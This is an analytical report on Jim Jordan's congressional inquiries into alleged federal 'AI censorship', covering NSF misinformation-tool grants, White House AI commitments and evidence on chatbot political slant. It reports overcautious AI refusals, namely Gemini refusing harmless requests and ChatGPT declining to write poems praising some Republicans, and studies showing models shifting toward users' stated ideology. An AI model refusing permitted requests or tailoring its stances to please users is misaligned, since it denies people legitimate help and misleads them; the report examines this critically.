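# Criticism of and responses to Jim Jordan's AI censorship investigations

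## What Jordan investigated and what he alleged

Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman from Ohio, has chaired the US House Judiciary Committee since January 2023. From 2024 he used that post to investigate whether President Joe Biden's administration had used artificial intelligence to censor people, either by paying for software that finds and flags their posts or by pressuring AI companies to change their models' output. His staff published their case in December 2024, and in March 2025 he wrote to sixteen technology companies asking for documents that might support it. Democrats and many of the researchers he accused reject the charge. His supporters see it as a timely warning about a technology that more and more people use to get information.

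Jordan entered the House in 2007. Grisales and Sprunt's *House GOP elects Ohio's Jim Jordan as new leader* (2026) describes him as a close ally of Donald Trump and a co-founder of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives. On 10 November 2026, House Republicans elected him to lead the party in the next Congress by 106 votes to 73, according to Associated Press' *Rep. Jim Jordan of Ohio elected to lead House Republicans* (2026). He will lead a minority because Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 seats (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). The majority party holds the committee chairs, so Jordan will lose his when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

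### What a chairman can demand

A committee chairman can write to anyone to ask for documents or an interview, and the recipient can ignore the letter or comply only in part without legal penalty. A subpoena, however, is a legal order. If a company defies one, the House can vote to hold it in contempt and refer the matter to the Justice Department for possible criminal prosecution, or ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Courts expect a congressional inquiry to serve a legislative purpose, so Jordan tends to mention in his requests the legislation that the documents would inform.

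The letter often comes first and the subpoena later. The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* page, an index of the chairman's correspondence, has several examples. Jordan wrote to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, on 23 April 2026, subpoenaed it on 20 May and threatened contempt on 25 June. Eight health insurers received letters on 15 December 2025 and subpoenas eight weeks later. A chairman's polite request therefore has some weight even without a penalty attached, because the recipient knows he can follow it with a subpoena.

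### From social media to AI

The AI inquiry grew out of an earlier one about social media. In January 2023, the new Republican majority created the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, which Jordan also chaired. In February, he asked the Justice Department for records from a lawsuit that Republican-led states had brought over online speech, according to The Hill's *Jim Jordan requests communications between Biden administration, social media companies* (2023). The House Judiciary Committee says it also issued subpoenas that month for documents on the large technology companies' dealings with the executive branch, including the FBI.

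Jordan suspected jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to suppress or change speech. Officials who want a post removed may have no power to remove it, but they can call the platform, complain in public, or hint at regulation. Some of this pressure is lawful. Masnick and Gellis write in *jawboning*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, that the Constitution allows officials to persuade a company but not to coerce it. This report later discusses how courts have tried to define that boundary.

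In May 2024 the committee and the Select Subcommittee published their fullest account of the social media campaign. According to the House Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), the White House spent months pressing Facebook, Google and Amazon over books, videos and posts. By the end of 2021, Facebook, YouTube and Amazon had changed their moderation policies in ways the committee called "directly responsive" to the administration's criticism.

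On 26 August 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's owner, Meta, wrote to Jordan that in 2021 senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months" to censor some COVID-19 content, including jokes and satire. Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House ‘Pressured’ Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024) quotes this passage. In a longer extract in Fox Business' *Meta CEO admits Biden-Harris admin pressured company to censor Americans*, Zuckerberg added that officials expressed a lot of frustration when Meta disagreed, that the pressure was wrong, and that he regretted not having been more outspoken about it. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg says White House pressured Facebook over COVID-19 content during pandemic* (2024) reports that he also promised to push back if it happened again.

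The letter is probably the best single piece of testimony Jordan has obtained. It confirms the pressure but gives weaker support to his account of who made the decisions. Zuckerberg wrote that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down", while also acknowledging that Meta had changed its enforcement in the wake of the pressure. The episode he described concerned posts on a social network in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so Jordan needed separate evidence for AI, though the Meta story gave him a pattern to look for.

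### The December 2024 report

On 18 December 2024, about two weeks before the Select Subcommittee ended, it and the Judiciary Committee published an interim staff report called *Censorship's Next Frontier*. The report, written by Republican staff, makes two claims that are easy to confuse because both contain the words "AI" and "censorship".

The subcommittee's staff called the first "AI-powered censorship", meaning the use of AI to catch what people post online. Software can sort through millions of messages, far more than human moderators can read, and flag those that match some description of misinformation. The staff alleged that the government was paying for such software, chiefly through National Science Foundation grants to universities and non-profit groups. The subcommittee had already attacked these grants in a February 2024 report. Representative Harriet Hageman of Wyoming, a Republican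 member of the subcommittee, summarises both reports on her website. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, she says that taxpayers were funding tools to censor online speech "at scale".

The second claim, "censored AI", is that officials pressed developers to alter their training data or their models' outputs, so that the answers users get have already been filtered to suit officials. This claim doesn't involve removing anyone's posts.

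A developer shapes a chatbot's answers first by choosing and filtering the text the model trains on, then by training it further on examples of good and bad answers, often rated by people. It can also give the finished model standing instructions and add filters that block certain requests or replies. The rules and training choices that determine what a model will say, show or refuse make up the developer's output policy, and every commercial chatbot has one. Refusing to explain how to make nerve gas is output policy, and so is a habit of giving both sides of the abortion debate. Jordan's second claim is that the Biden administration influenced these choices. His staff cited Google's Gemini, whose image generator drew historical figures with the wrong race in early 2024, as an example of the result.

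### The alleged chain of pressure

The staff built the second claim from a series of public documents and agreements.

The series starts with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. A law enacted in January 2021 directed NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST circulated drafts in 2022 and published the final version in January 2023. The framework lists fairness, with "harmful bias" controlled, among the traits of a trustworthy AI system. NIST defines bias broadly to include skewed data, the habits of institutions, and the blind spots of the people who build and use a system. Statisticians can measure some of this, but other parts require judgement about what a fair answer would be. Jordan objects to any federal role in that judgement.

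In October 2022, while NIST was still drafting, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles without legal force. One principle was protection from "algorithmic discrimination", which occurs when automated systems treat people worse because of race, sex, religion or a similar trait. Obvious examples are software that screens job applicants or scores loans. According to Jordan, applying the same phrase to a chatbot creates a reason to change what it says about contested subjects.

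The companies themselves became involved through the voluntary commitments. Seven signed in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. Most of the promises have little to do with opinion. The companies agreed to have testers attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, guard the models against theft, share information about risks with one another and with governments, let outsiders report flaws, and develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images. The two promises more relevant to Jordan were to report publicly on their models' limits, including effects on fairness and bias, and to prioritise research on social risks, including how to avoid harmful bias and discrimination. The pledges set no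 penalty for breaking them, although the Federal Trade Commission can in general pursue a company that deceives consumers about its own conduct.

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 introduced mandatory requirements. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national security, to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The order also directed agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination and NIST to write a companion to its framework covering generative AI, which produces text and images. NIST published the companion in July 2024. Its twelve categories of risk include harmful bias and "information integrity", which covers misinformation.

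Jordan's account ends with the AI Safety Institute, which the administration set up inside NIST in November 2023 to test advanced models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the institute access to major new models before and after their release. According to Jordan, officials who had spent two years asking for less bias could then examine a product before the public saw it.

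None of these documents orders a company to suppress an opinion, but the staff's argument requires only that the government have leverage over AI companies. A company that expects Congress and the agencies to regulate it, and that hopes to sell to the government, has reason to treat a request as closer to a demand. If enough requests seek the same thing, the company may adjust its models without anyone issuing a threat. This is a coherent account of how pressure could work, and Zuckerberg's letter makes it easier to believe. But it needs evidence from inside the companies, since public documents can show what officials asked for but not what a developer changed because of it.

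The report ended with four recommendations to Congress:

1. Keep the federal government out of private companies' decisions about algorithms and training data where those decisions concern "misinformation" or "bias".
2. Stop federal funding of research related to censorship.
3. Stop working with foreign bodies on AI regulation that leads to censorship.
4. Avoid needless AI regulation that gives the government coercive leverage over developers.

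The fourth has the broadest implications because, if accepted, it would also count against many AI laws that don't mention speech. Any licensing scheme or testing requirement gives officials something to bargain with.

### The March 2025 letters

On 13 March 2025, Jordan wrote to sixteen technology companies requesting documents. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the recipients as Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. These are the sixteen signers of the voluntary commitments, except that the letter went to Alphabet rather than its subsidiary Google, which had signed. Elon Musk's xAI had not signed and did not receive a letter. The stated aim was to learn how far the executive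 branch had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies to censor speech, and to inform legislation.

Jordan's request was very wide. It covered 1 January 2020 to 20 January 2025, a period that includes the last year of Trump's first term and begins nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* quotes the request at length. Jordan wanted all documents about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of an AI system's content, inputs, outputs, training datasets or algorithms. He asked for the companies' exchanges with the administration, their internal messages about those exchanges, and their discussions with third parties. The wording isn't limited to politics, so it would also cover a company's records if it had talked with officials about stopping its model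 from helping someone build a weapon. The companies had two weeks, until 27 March, to answer.

Jordan's letters to the sixteen companies requested documents and came without subpoenas, but several outlets reported otherwise. Engadget made the mistake in its headline and wrote in the article that Jordan had sent the companies "subpoenas". The Verge's *House GOP subpoenas Big Tech for evidence that Biden made AI woke* described letters "accompanying the subpoenas". The committee's index lists all sixteen as letters "for information", while labelling other items from the same weeks "Subpoena". When Jordan does issue a subpoena, the paperwork is explicit. A later letter to TikTok from the House Judiciary Committee (2026) cites his earlier letter to the company with the note "attaching subpoena". The trade press reported the requests correctly at the time, and MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks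 documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025) describes Jordan as writing to the companies.

Jordan's AI letter is easy to confuse with his subpoenas from the same period. In late February he subpoenaed eight technology companies over foreign governments' speech rules, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025), and five of the eight later received the AI letter. On 6 March he subpoenaed Alphabet again, this time over the Biden administration's alleged censorship campaign. Alphabet therefore received two subpoenas and the AI letter from Jordan in a little over two weeks.

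Whether subpoenas on the AI question followed is harder to establish. OpenAI received one in November 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reports that it concerned the company's dealings with foreign governments. The committee's index, which runs to late July 2026, lists no subpoena to any of the sixteen about Biden-era pressure on their AI models, but the index has gaps, including the November subpoena to OpenAI. On the public record, then, Jordan requested this material but did not compel it, though he has until 3 January 2027 to do so. The health insurers, by contrast, were subpoenaed eight weeks after receiving letters.

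## AI tools for flagging misinformation and the researchers' replies

Jordan's staff first made the charge of "AI-powered censorship" on 6 February 2024, in an interim report on the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. The Select Subcommittee took it up the same morning at the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024). Jordan also subpoenaed NSF that day, complaining that it "has not produced the highest priority documents", according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024).

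### Track F and its four best-known projects

The money at issue came from Track F of the Convergence Accelerator, an NSF programme that awards grants in two stages. NSF opened the track in 2021 to fund tools and teaching materials that would increase public trust in information about health, climate, news and other subjects. That September it gave twelve teams $750,000 each to develop their ideas, and in 2022 it gave six of them a further $5 million each, for a total of $39 million. An NSF spokesman later told The Federalist that Congress had asked the agency to address "safety, ethics and adversarial influence online" (*After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing*).

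The twelve teams shared little beyond the theme. Ohio State University studied how AI could help first responders handle a rush of information during a disaster, and part of a University of Washington project taught rural library users to avoid Craigslist scams. Jordan's staff concentrated on four projects that had received a combined $13 million, according to The College Fix, a conservative news site about universities.

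WiseDex, at the University of Michigan, received $750,000 to help social media companies find posts that broke their misinformation rules. Course Correct, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, received $5.75 million for a dashboard for journalists, health bodies and election officials. The dashboard used machine learning to find the networks where false claims about vaccines or elections were spreading, so that reporters could correct them. Search Lit, run through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), received $750,000 to teach people to judge what they found online.

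The fourth project, Co-Insights, came from Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers, and received $5.75 million. Asian-American and Pacific Islander users would forward suspicious messages to a tipline and receive a fact-check or context in reply. Algorithms would also scan millions of posts and match them to known false stories. Hageman told the hearing that Meedan's pitch described monitoring 750,000 blogs and articles a day. Her colleague Kelly Armstrong of North Dakota added that Meedan planned to use its relationships with social media firms. Lee Fang, an independent journalist invited by the Republicans, reminded members that in 2012 both parties had objected when the Department of Homeland Security hired a contractor merely to watch social media.

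### How WiseDex would have worked

WiseDex comes closest to what Jordan describes, because its intended users were platform moderators. Its leaders described the full design to NSF when they applied for the $5 million (Resnick and Berinsky, in *NSF Convergence Accelerator Track F*).

WiseDex would have started from a platform's existing rule. Twitter's COVID-19 policy, for example, covered posts that "misrepresent the protective effect of vaccines". Software can't easily search for anything so general, so WiseDex would have split the rule into specific claims, such as that vaccines suppress the immune response. Paid online workers, assisted by AI, would collect possible claims from published fact-checks and suspicious posts. An expert would assemble the evidence on each claim, and a jury of ordinary people would decide whether it met criteria taken from several platforms' policies. More workers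 would then write search terms in several languages and gather examples of posts that did and did not make the claim.

The platform's staff would then take over. They would drop any criteria that didn't match the platform's rules. Then they would either run the searches for the claims they cared about or pass posts through software that returned the most likely matches. Matching posts would go into a queue for human reviewers. If a reviewer agreed that a post made the claim, the platform would apply its own penalty. Twitter put information labels on posts that misstated vaccine protection, but removed those alleging a deliberate conspiracy by powerful people. Other platforms might show the post to fewer users.

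Resnick and Berinsky argued that this would make enforcement more even. In one sample of misinformation they cited, Facebook had failed to label 29% of the English posts and 70% of the Spanish ones. They accepted that "some enforcement errors will be inevitable" and planned surveys on how many wrongly flagged posts the public would tolerate.

The researchers say any restriction of speech happens at the last step, when a private company enforces its own rule. Jordan's side says the censorship happens earlier, in the judgement about which claims are false and in the federal funding for it. Representative Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, said that NSF funds universities, the universities build tools, and the technology companies use them to distance themselves from the censorship. The Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that campaigns against such programmes, called WiseDex's claim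 profiles databases of "banned keywords". That description gets the mechanism wrong, since a keyword match would only have sent a post to a reviewer.

Other parts of the plan support the critics better. WiseDex's public summary invited government agencies to get in touch if they had claims to suggest for the database, so an official could have started the process that ended with a flagged post. The team also planned public report cards showing how much harmful misinformation each platform had acted on, which would have given a company with a poor score a reason to enforce more. Jordan's staff had accused misinformation researchers of a similar tactic, publishing blog posts or papers to "generate a communications moment" against a platform that was slow to act. WiseDex also expected to receive misleading election posts from the Election Integrity Partnership, a university project that Jordan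 accuses of sending platforms thousands of links to censor in 2020. A platform could have ignored all of this, but it would have been under some pressure not to.

### What the researchers wrote to NSF

Jordan's best evidence is the applicants' own language. Notes from Michigan's first presentation to NSF describe a service for platforms that want to hand difficult judgements to an outsider, "by externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, read out slides that described WiseDex as a way for platforms to get "good PR" and "get people off our backs". The second phrase was apparently written in the voice of a potential customer.

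These lines seriously damage the researchers' case. The team itself used the word "censorship" for what platforms do, which makes it harder to dismiss the word as a partisan slur. The pitch also weakens the argument that the platform makes the decision. If the product appeals because someone else takes responsibility for difficult decisions, a busy moderation team will probably accept most of what it receives. But the notes contain no suggestion that NSF would choose the claims or order a removal.

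The MIT documents are more embarrassing than incriminating. The team proposed a "proactive suite" of tools for rural and indigenous communities, veterans, older adults and military families, whom it considered unusually susceptible to misinformation. Jordan also quoted a passage, which Gaetz attributed to the same team, about people who hold "the Bible and the Constitution as sacred" and prefer primary sources to expert consensus. Jordan paraphrased this as saying that such people are "too stupid to know what's true". Many of them would read it that way, and a public agency that funds such descriptions of taxpayers should expect anger.

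Search Lit was a project to teach people to assess claims for themselves. Jordan treated a line from its proposal, "Reactive content moderation is too slow and ineffective", as a plan for faster censorship, and Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky imagined a keyboard that refuses to type forbidden words. Given the project's purpose, the line reads more naturally as an argument for an alternative to moderation.

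The staff also obtained notes on how NSF and its grantees planned to handle the press after critical coverage. The advice was to stress the "pro-democracy" and "non-ideological" nature of the work, give examples from both sides and "use sports metaphors". They also discussed blacklisting some media outlets, though at least one Michigan researcher objected because of how it would look. Katelynn Richardson, a Daily Caller News Foundation reporter whose questions had prompted some of this planning, asked the subcommittee why an agency that avoids scrutiny should fund tools that tell reporters what is true. Her question is a fair one about NSF's conduct, but it doesn't help show what the tools did.

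### The replies

Jordan had already sent Michael Wagner, the journalism professor behind Course Correct, a letter asking for documents and, a month later, a subpoena, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Misinformation research plows ahead—but so do detractors*. When the report came out, Wagner told The College Fix it was interesting to appear in a report on censorship "when our project censors exactly no one". This is a strong answer for his own project, because a dashboard that helps a reporter write a correction adds speech and leaves the original post in place. Critics can still make the separate objection that the government is paying for one side of an argument.

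Paul Resnick, who directed WiseDex, referred the same outlet to the project's website, which describes the tool as a way to enforce platforms' existing policies. Meedan later told The Federalist that its tools were "opt-in and only provided additional information". NSF told the Washington Examiner that it "does not engage in censorship and has no role in content policies or regulations".

The senior Democrats on the House Science Committee, which oversees NSF, replied the next day in the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (2024). Zoe Lofgren, Valerie Foushee and Haley Stevens accused Jordan of a year-long campaign to intimidate scientists and compared it to earlier Republican attacks on climate researchers. They said the people he targeted, including undergraduate and graduate students, had faced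 "death threats by online mobs", and argued that he was helping Russia, China and other countries that spread disinformation in the United States. The threats are a serious consequence of naming researchers in a political fight, but the three called the attack "baseless" without discussing the WiseDex pitch or any other document in the report.

Democrats at the hearing mostly avoided the documents too. Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called the proceedings a "merry-go-round" of conspiracy theories and complained that Jordan gave her side almost no notice of topics or witnesses. She later warned that such hearings discourage people who protect the country from cyber threats, though she also called the Republican witnesses' information "interesting" and worth considering. Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida said that the subcommittee stood on a "bogus foundation" and that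 seven hearings had produced no real evidence that the government had silenced conservatives. She then asked about abortion under a second Trump presidency. The two parties barely discussed the same subject, apart from a dispute over whether ChatGPT would write poems praising Republicans.

Norman Eisen, a former ambassador whom the Democrats had invited, came closest to a direct answer. He said the First Amendment allows officials to tell AI companies their concerns and to "support scientific or scholarly research on AI". He acknowledged that he had read the report quickly, but said much of its evidence appeared to concern legitimate sponsorship of research. He accused Gaetz of quoting the MIT material out of context and asked the committee to release its interview with Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher. Gaetz replied that Starbird's grant was a different one.

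Some of the concern came from outside the Republican Party. Greg Lukianoff, who described himself as left-wing, runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a non-partisan free-speech group. He said the group had raised concerns about federal funding of AI that targets speech, including "microaggressions". Richardson had cited one such grant, separate from Track F, in which the NSF gave $550,000 to the University of Washington. Lukianoff thought it "very unscientific" to suppose that an AI could decide what is polite for everyone.

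### Did any of the tools remove a post?

At the House Judiciary Committee's hearing, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, pressed Fang to agree that the grants had by definition abridged free speech. Fang first answered, "I believe the potential is there." Asked again, he said the concern was there, and then that "if there is evidence" of the government using such contracts to censor Americans, "then of course". Issa replied that there clearly was such evidence, and moved on to another witness without giving an example. Fang's caution matters because he had reported on government requests to Twitter and was sympathetic to Jordan's inquiry.

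On the available evidence, Jordan's staff found a plan for a moderation tool, WiseDex, but no censorship carried out with it. Nobody at the hearing identified a post that any of the four tools had removed, and the staff wrote that the technologies "can be used" to restrict viewpoints. WiseDex had found six potential customers interested in a trial, two of them very large platforms, but NSF rejected its application for the second grant. The project ended in 2023, according to its archived website, which still includes an invitation for inquiries from potential clients. Trust Lab, one of its partners, already offered platforms similar software, which matched posts to published fact-checks but didn't use the WiseDex claims.

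NSF made its second-phase choices in 2022, before Jordan became chairman. It declined to fund the project that most resembled the censorship machine he later accused it of building.

### What happened to the grants

By spring 2025 most of Track F had finished or was winding down. Co-Insights ended in 2024, and Search Lit had received only the first grant. Course Correct had become Chime In, which promotes health information through paid posts. Its university told The Federalist that Chime In avoids content moderation, and NSF told the magazine that Track F would make no more awards. The Federalist concluded that taxpayers had paid tens of millions of dollars "for nothing at all" except temporary jobs. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the fear that the tools were silencing people on a vast scale.

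The larger cut came after Trump returned to office. On 20 January 2025 he signed an order on "ending federal censorship", in which he accused the government of violating Americans' speech rights "under the guise of combatting" misinformation, as quoted in the science magazine Eos. On 18 April NSF announced that it had terminated awards that no longer matched its priorities, including awards on misinformation. It would not support research meant to combat misinformation if the research "could be used to infringe" on protected speech in a way that "advances a preferred narrative", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The phrase "could be used" is broad, because a study of why people believe rumours could help someone design a moderation system even if its author never intended that.

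NSF would not say how many awards it had cancelled or what they were worth. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) put the agency's cancellations in the hundreds, which also included work on diversity. In Don Moynihan's newsletter, a person who had overseen NSF reviews described some of the affected projects, including one that helped a museum put its collections online, and asked whether they sounded like "taxpayer funded censorship" (Moynihan, *I oversaw rigorous review of NSF-funded research on misinformation*). In April 2026, NSF's *Updates on priorities* still listed whether it funds misinformation research among applicants' frequently asked questions.

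Jordan was partly responsible for the end of these grants. His subpoenas produced the pitch notes and emails that became the best material for the campaign against them, and Trump's order adopted the same argument. But Richardson was reporting on Track F before Jordan's staff published anything, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, separately questioned NSF's director about "censorship projects", according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Censorship*. Massie's bill to ban the funding, which he presented at the hearing, did not end it. NSF cited Trump's order to justify the terminations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, and Trump could sign that order only because he had won the 2024 election.

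## The evidence that federal pressure changed what AI models say

Jordan's claim about "censored AI" has three parts: that chatbots' answers lean left, that the Biden administration asked companies to change their models, and that this request caused the lean. Proving the first two would not prove the third, because a model can lean left for reasons unrelated to the federal government.

The Biden administration publicly called for less harmful bias or discrimination in AI through the voluntary commitments, the NIST framework and an executive order. But Jordan has produced nothing about AI as specific as his evidence on social media. At the February 2024 hearing, he read out an email that a White House official sent Twitter on 23 January 2021, asking the company to start removing, "ASAP", a tweet by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. about a death after a COVID-19 vaccination. Nobody has published a similar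 message asking a developer to change its model's answers on a particular subject.

### Gemini's historical images

Jordan's staff used Google's Gemini as their main evidence that the request had changed what AI models produce. Google made the chatbot able to generate images of people at the start of February 2024. Within weeks, users were sharing its images of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943, and of American founders who were not white. Google suspended the feature on 22 February.

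An image model learns from pictures on the internet and reproduces their imbalances, so a request for a doctor may mostly return white men. Developers can correct for this by training the model to vary the people it draws, or by adding instructions to the user's request before the model receives it. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a Google senior vice president, explained the next day that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

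Gemini is a reasonable example for Jordan to choose. Google had signed the voluntary commitments seven months before an attempt to reduce bias made Gemini misrepresent history. But the order of events is weak evidence of cause, and the staff hedged accordingly in the December 2024 report, writing that the administration's pressure "may have" contributed.

A Google employee had also told the staff that external testing, in which outsiders examine a model for faults, was the only practice in the commitments that Google was not already following. If that is right, Google was working on bias before it signed, so the pledge can't have started that work.

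The companies' earlier statements support the employee. In its AI principles, published in 2018 during Trump's first term, Google promised to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. In July 2022, OpenAI announced that its image generator, DALL-E 2, would vary the race and sex of people when a user hadn't specified them. OpenAI made this announcement three months before the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a year before companies made the voluntary commitments to the White House.

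The interview doesn't rule out federal influence, however. A company may pursue an existing practice harder once officials are watching, and the employee's answer concerned which practices Google followed, not how strongly it tuned Gemini. External testing could also have pushed the model in one direction if the testers complained about too little diversity, though Jordan's staff published no evidence that they did.

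Witnesses can also be wrong about whether the government pressured a company. Representative Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat, told the February 2024 hearing that the committee had interviewed more than 30 people and that every one had denied that the government pressured, threatened or coerced a social media company. Six months later, Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan that officials had repeatedly pressured Meta.

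Internal Google documents would be stronger evidence. Jordan had a similar document for Amazon, an email in which an employee asked whether the administration was "asking us to remove books" or was more concerned about search results. The equivalent for Gemini would be a message linking the image tuning to a conversation with officials, or records showing that Google strengthened the tuning after such a conversation. The staff published neither. The Gemini images show that a clumsy correction for bias can produce falsehoods, but the case that federal pressure caused this one rests on timing.

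### The poems about Jim Jordan

There was more dispute over political slant. Lukianoff told the hearing that his free-speech group had asked ChatGPT for a poem about why Jordan was the best politician in the country, and that it refused. The group then made the same request for every member. He said ChatGPT wrote poems for all the Democrats, refused for Jordan and Dan Bishop of North Carolina, and produced only "generic" verses for Gaetz and Hageman.

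Plaskett soon said that her staff had obtained a poem about Jordan from ChatGPT. She began to read it aloud, but Jordan stopped her and let her put it in the record. She eventually submitted twelve poems, which the House Judiciary Committee lists as written by ChatGPT 3.5. One praised Plaskett and eleven praised Republicans, including all four whom Lukianoff had named. Warren Davidson of Ohio, the subcommittee's newest member, was its only Republican without a poem.

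Both of them could have been reporting accurately. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a poem once and a refusal the next time. If it refuses 30% of the time, the chance that the first tester gets a refusal and the second gets a poem is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. The reverse order is equally likely, so two testers would get different results 42% of the time even if the model had not changed.

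Lukianoff had anticipated this objection. He acknowledged that the answers differ "when you ask it different times", but said the inconsistency always favoured one side. His logic is sound, since a model could refuse 30% of requests about Republicans and 5% of those about Democrats, and both parties would still see some refusals and some answers. But asking once about each member is not enough to establish such a gap. The subcommittee had twelve Republicans and nine Democrats, so two refusals distributed at random would both fall on Republicans 31% of the time. Counting the two generic poems as failures too reduces the figure to 8%, which is more suggestive, but whether to count them is a matter of judgment.

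Plaskett's poems are no better as a measurement. If ChatGPT refused 30% of requests about Republicans, eleven successes in a row would happen only 2% of the time, so a clean run would be decent evidence against a refusal rate that high. However, she didn't say how many attempts her staff had needed. The prompts also varied, and only those for Hageman and Russell Fry named the member's state. A fair test would give one version of the model the same prompt many times for each politician, each time in a new conversation, and count every refusal. About 60 requests per party would usually be enough to detect a difference between refusal rates of 30% and 10%.

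Lukianoff's explanation for the slant also supports Jordan's case less than his poem does. He told Davidson that the people who program AI are "overwhelmingly elite college graduates" and that many have distressing ideas about free speech. He attributed the bias he had found to their politics, though he also feared that regulation would make the problem worse by leaving a few companies in control. If he is right, the models could have acquired the bias without any request from the White House.

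Some critics still argue from single prompts. Fox News, which reviewed a recording, reported that the author Wynton Hall asked Gemini to identify senators whose statements broke its hate speech policies, and that Gemini named several Republicans and no Democrats. Google replied that Gemini's answers "aren't always perfect" and that surveys rank it among the least biased chatbots.

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to AI companies that Republicans rely on anecdotes and mistake "fact-based outcomes" for bias. He also relied on an anecdote, citing a statement by xAI's chatbot, Grok, that the company had "tried to train me to appeal to the right". Chatbots' statements about their own training are unreliable, so this is weaker evidence than Lukianoff's screenshots.

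### Larger studies of political slant

Researchers who ask far more questions have mostly found the lean that Lukianoff described. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a paper on how ChatGPT responds to users' politics, summarises their finding that people saw a leftward slant across the models and preferred more neutral answers. Democrats as well as Republicans saw the slant.

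This method measures how readers perceive an answer. It doesn't show whether an answer seems left-wing because the model is unfair or because, as Markey argues, the facts suit one party. Markey would still need to show that the facts explain the pattern, and many political questions depend on values that facts can't settle.

A study closer to the poem dispute is IssueBench, by Paul Röttger and colleagues, which tests models as writing assistants. The researchers took 212 political issues and about 3,900 ways of requesting a piece of writing from real users' conversations, then combined them into 2.49 million prompts, so a single unusual reply has little effect on the results. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the researchers found persistent biases that varied by issue, and that the models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on a subset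 of issues.

The slant is real, but it varies with the wording of the question and the user's stated ideology. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested models on pairs of questions that were the same in substance but used different sides' terminology. Changing the terminology reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models. Models also moved towards a user's position when the user stated an ideology. A conservative and a liberal who investigate the same chatbot in their own vocabulary may therefore get different results, even if each repeats the test many times.

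*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that models often took opposing stances on the same issue. Grok-3-mini's positions changed least when the prompt varied, and Mistral-7B's changed most. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to favour the side whose language the user wrote in, which is hard to attribute to political instructions.

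None of these studies was designed to test for federal pressure, but the survey by Westwood and his colleagues allows a rough comparison. If the voluntary commitments had pushed models to the left, models from the companies that signed should look more slanted than models from those that didn't. Respondents rated the models from OpenAI, which signed, furthest left. But they placed xAI, which never signed, second, and rated the models from Google, which signed and produced the Gemini images, least slanted. The comparison covers only a handful of companies, and a company that didn't sign can still pick up its rivals' slant by training its models on text their chatbots wrote. Still, the pattern doesn't support the idea that the commitments caused the slant.

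### What the companies have given Jordan

The March 2025 letters gave Jordan a chance to get evidence on whether federal pressure changed what AI models say. Twenty months after the deadline for replies, the House Judiciary Committee has published no findings about the sixteen companies and none of their answers or internal documents. In early December 2026, the home page of the committee's Republicans featured new reports on sports broadcasting, medical residencies, Brazil and sanctuary cities, but nothing on AI models. The home page may not reflect unfinished work, but it suggests what the committee wanted people to notice.

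The silence could mean that the companies sent little material, that what they sent was uninteresting, or that Jordan's staff turned to other work. It is still some evidence against his theory, because after January 2025 a company with proof that Biden officials had bullied it over its chatbot had good reason to share that proof with the Republican Congress and president. The company would have had to admit to changing its product under pressure, but Meta had already made a similar admission about Facebook and seems to have suffered little for it.

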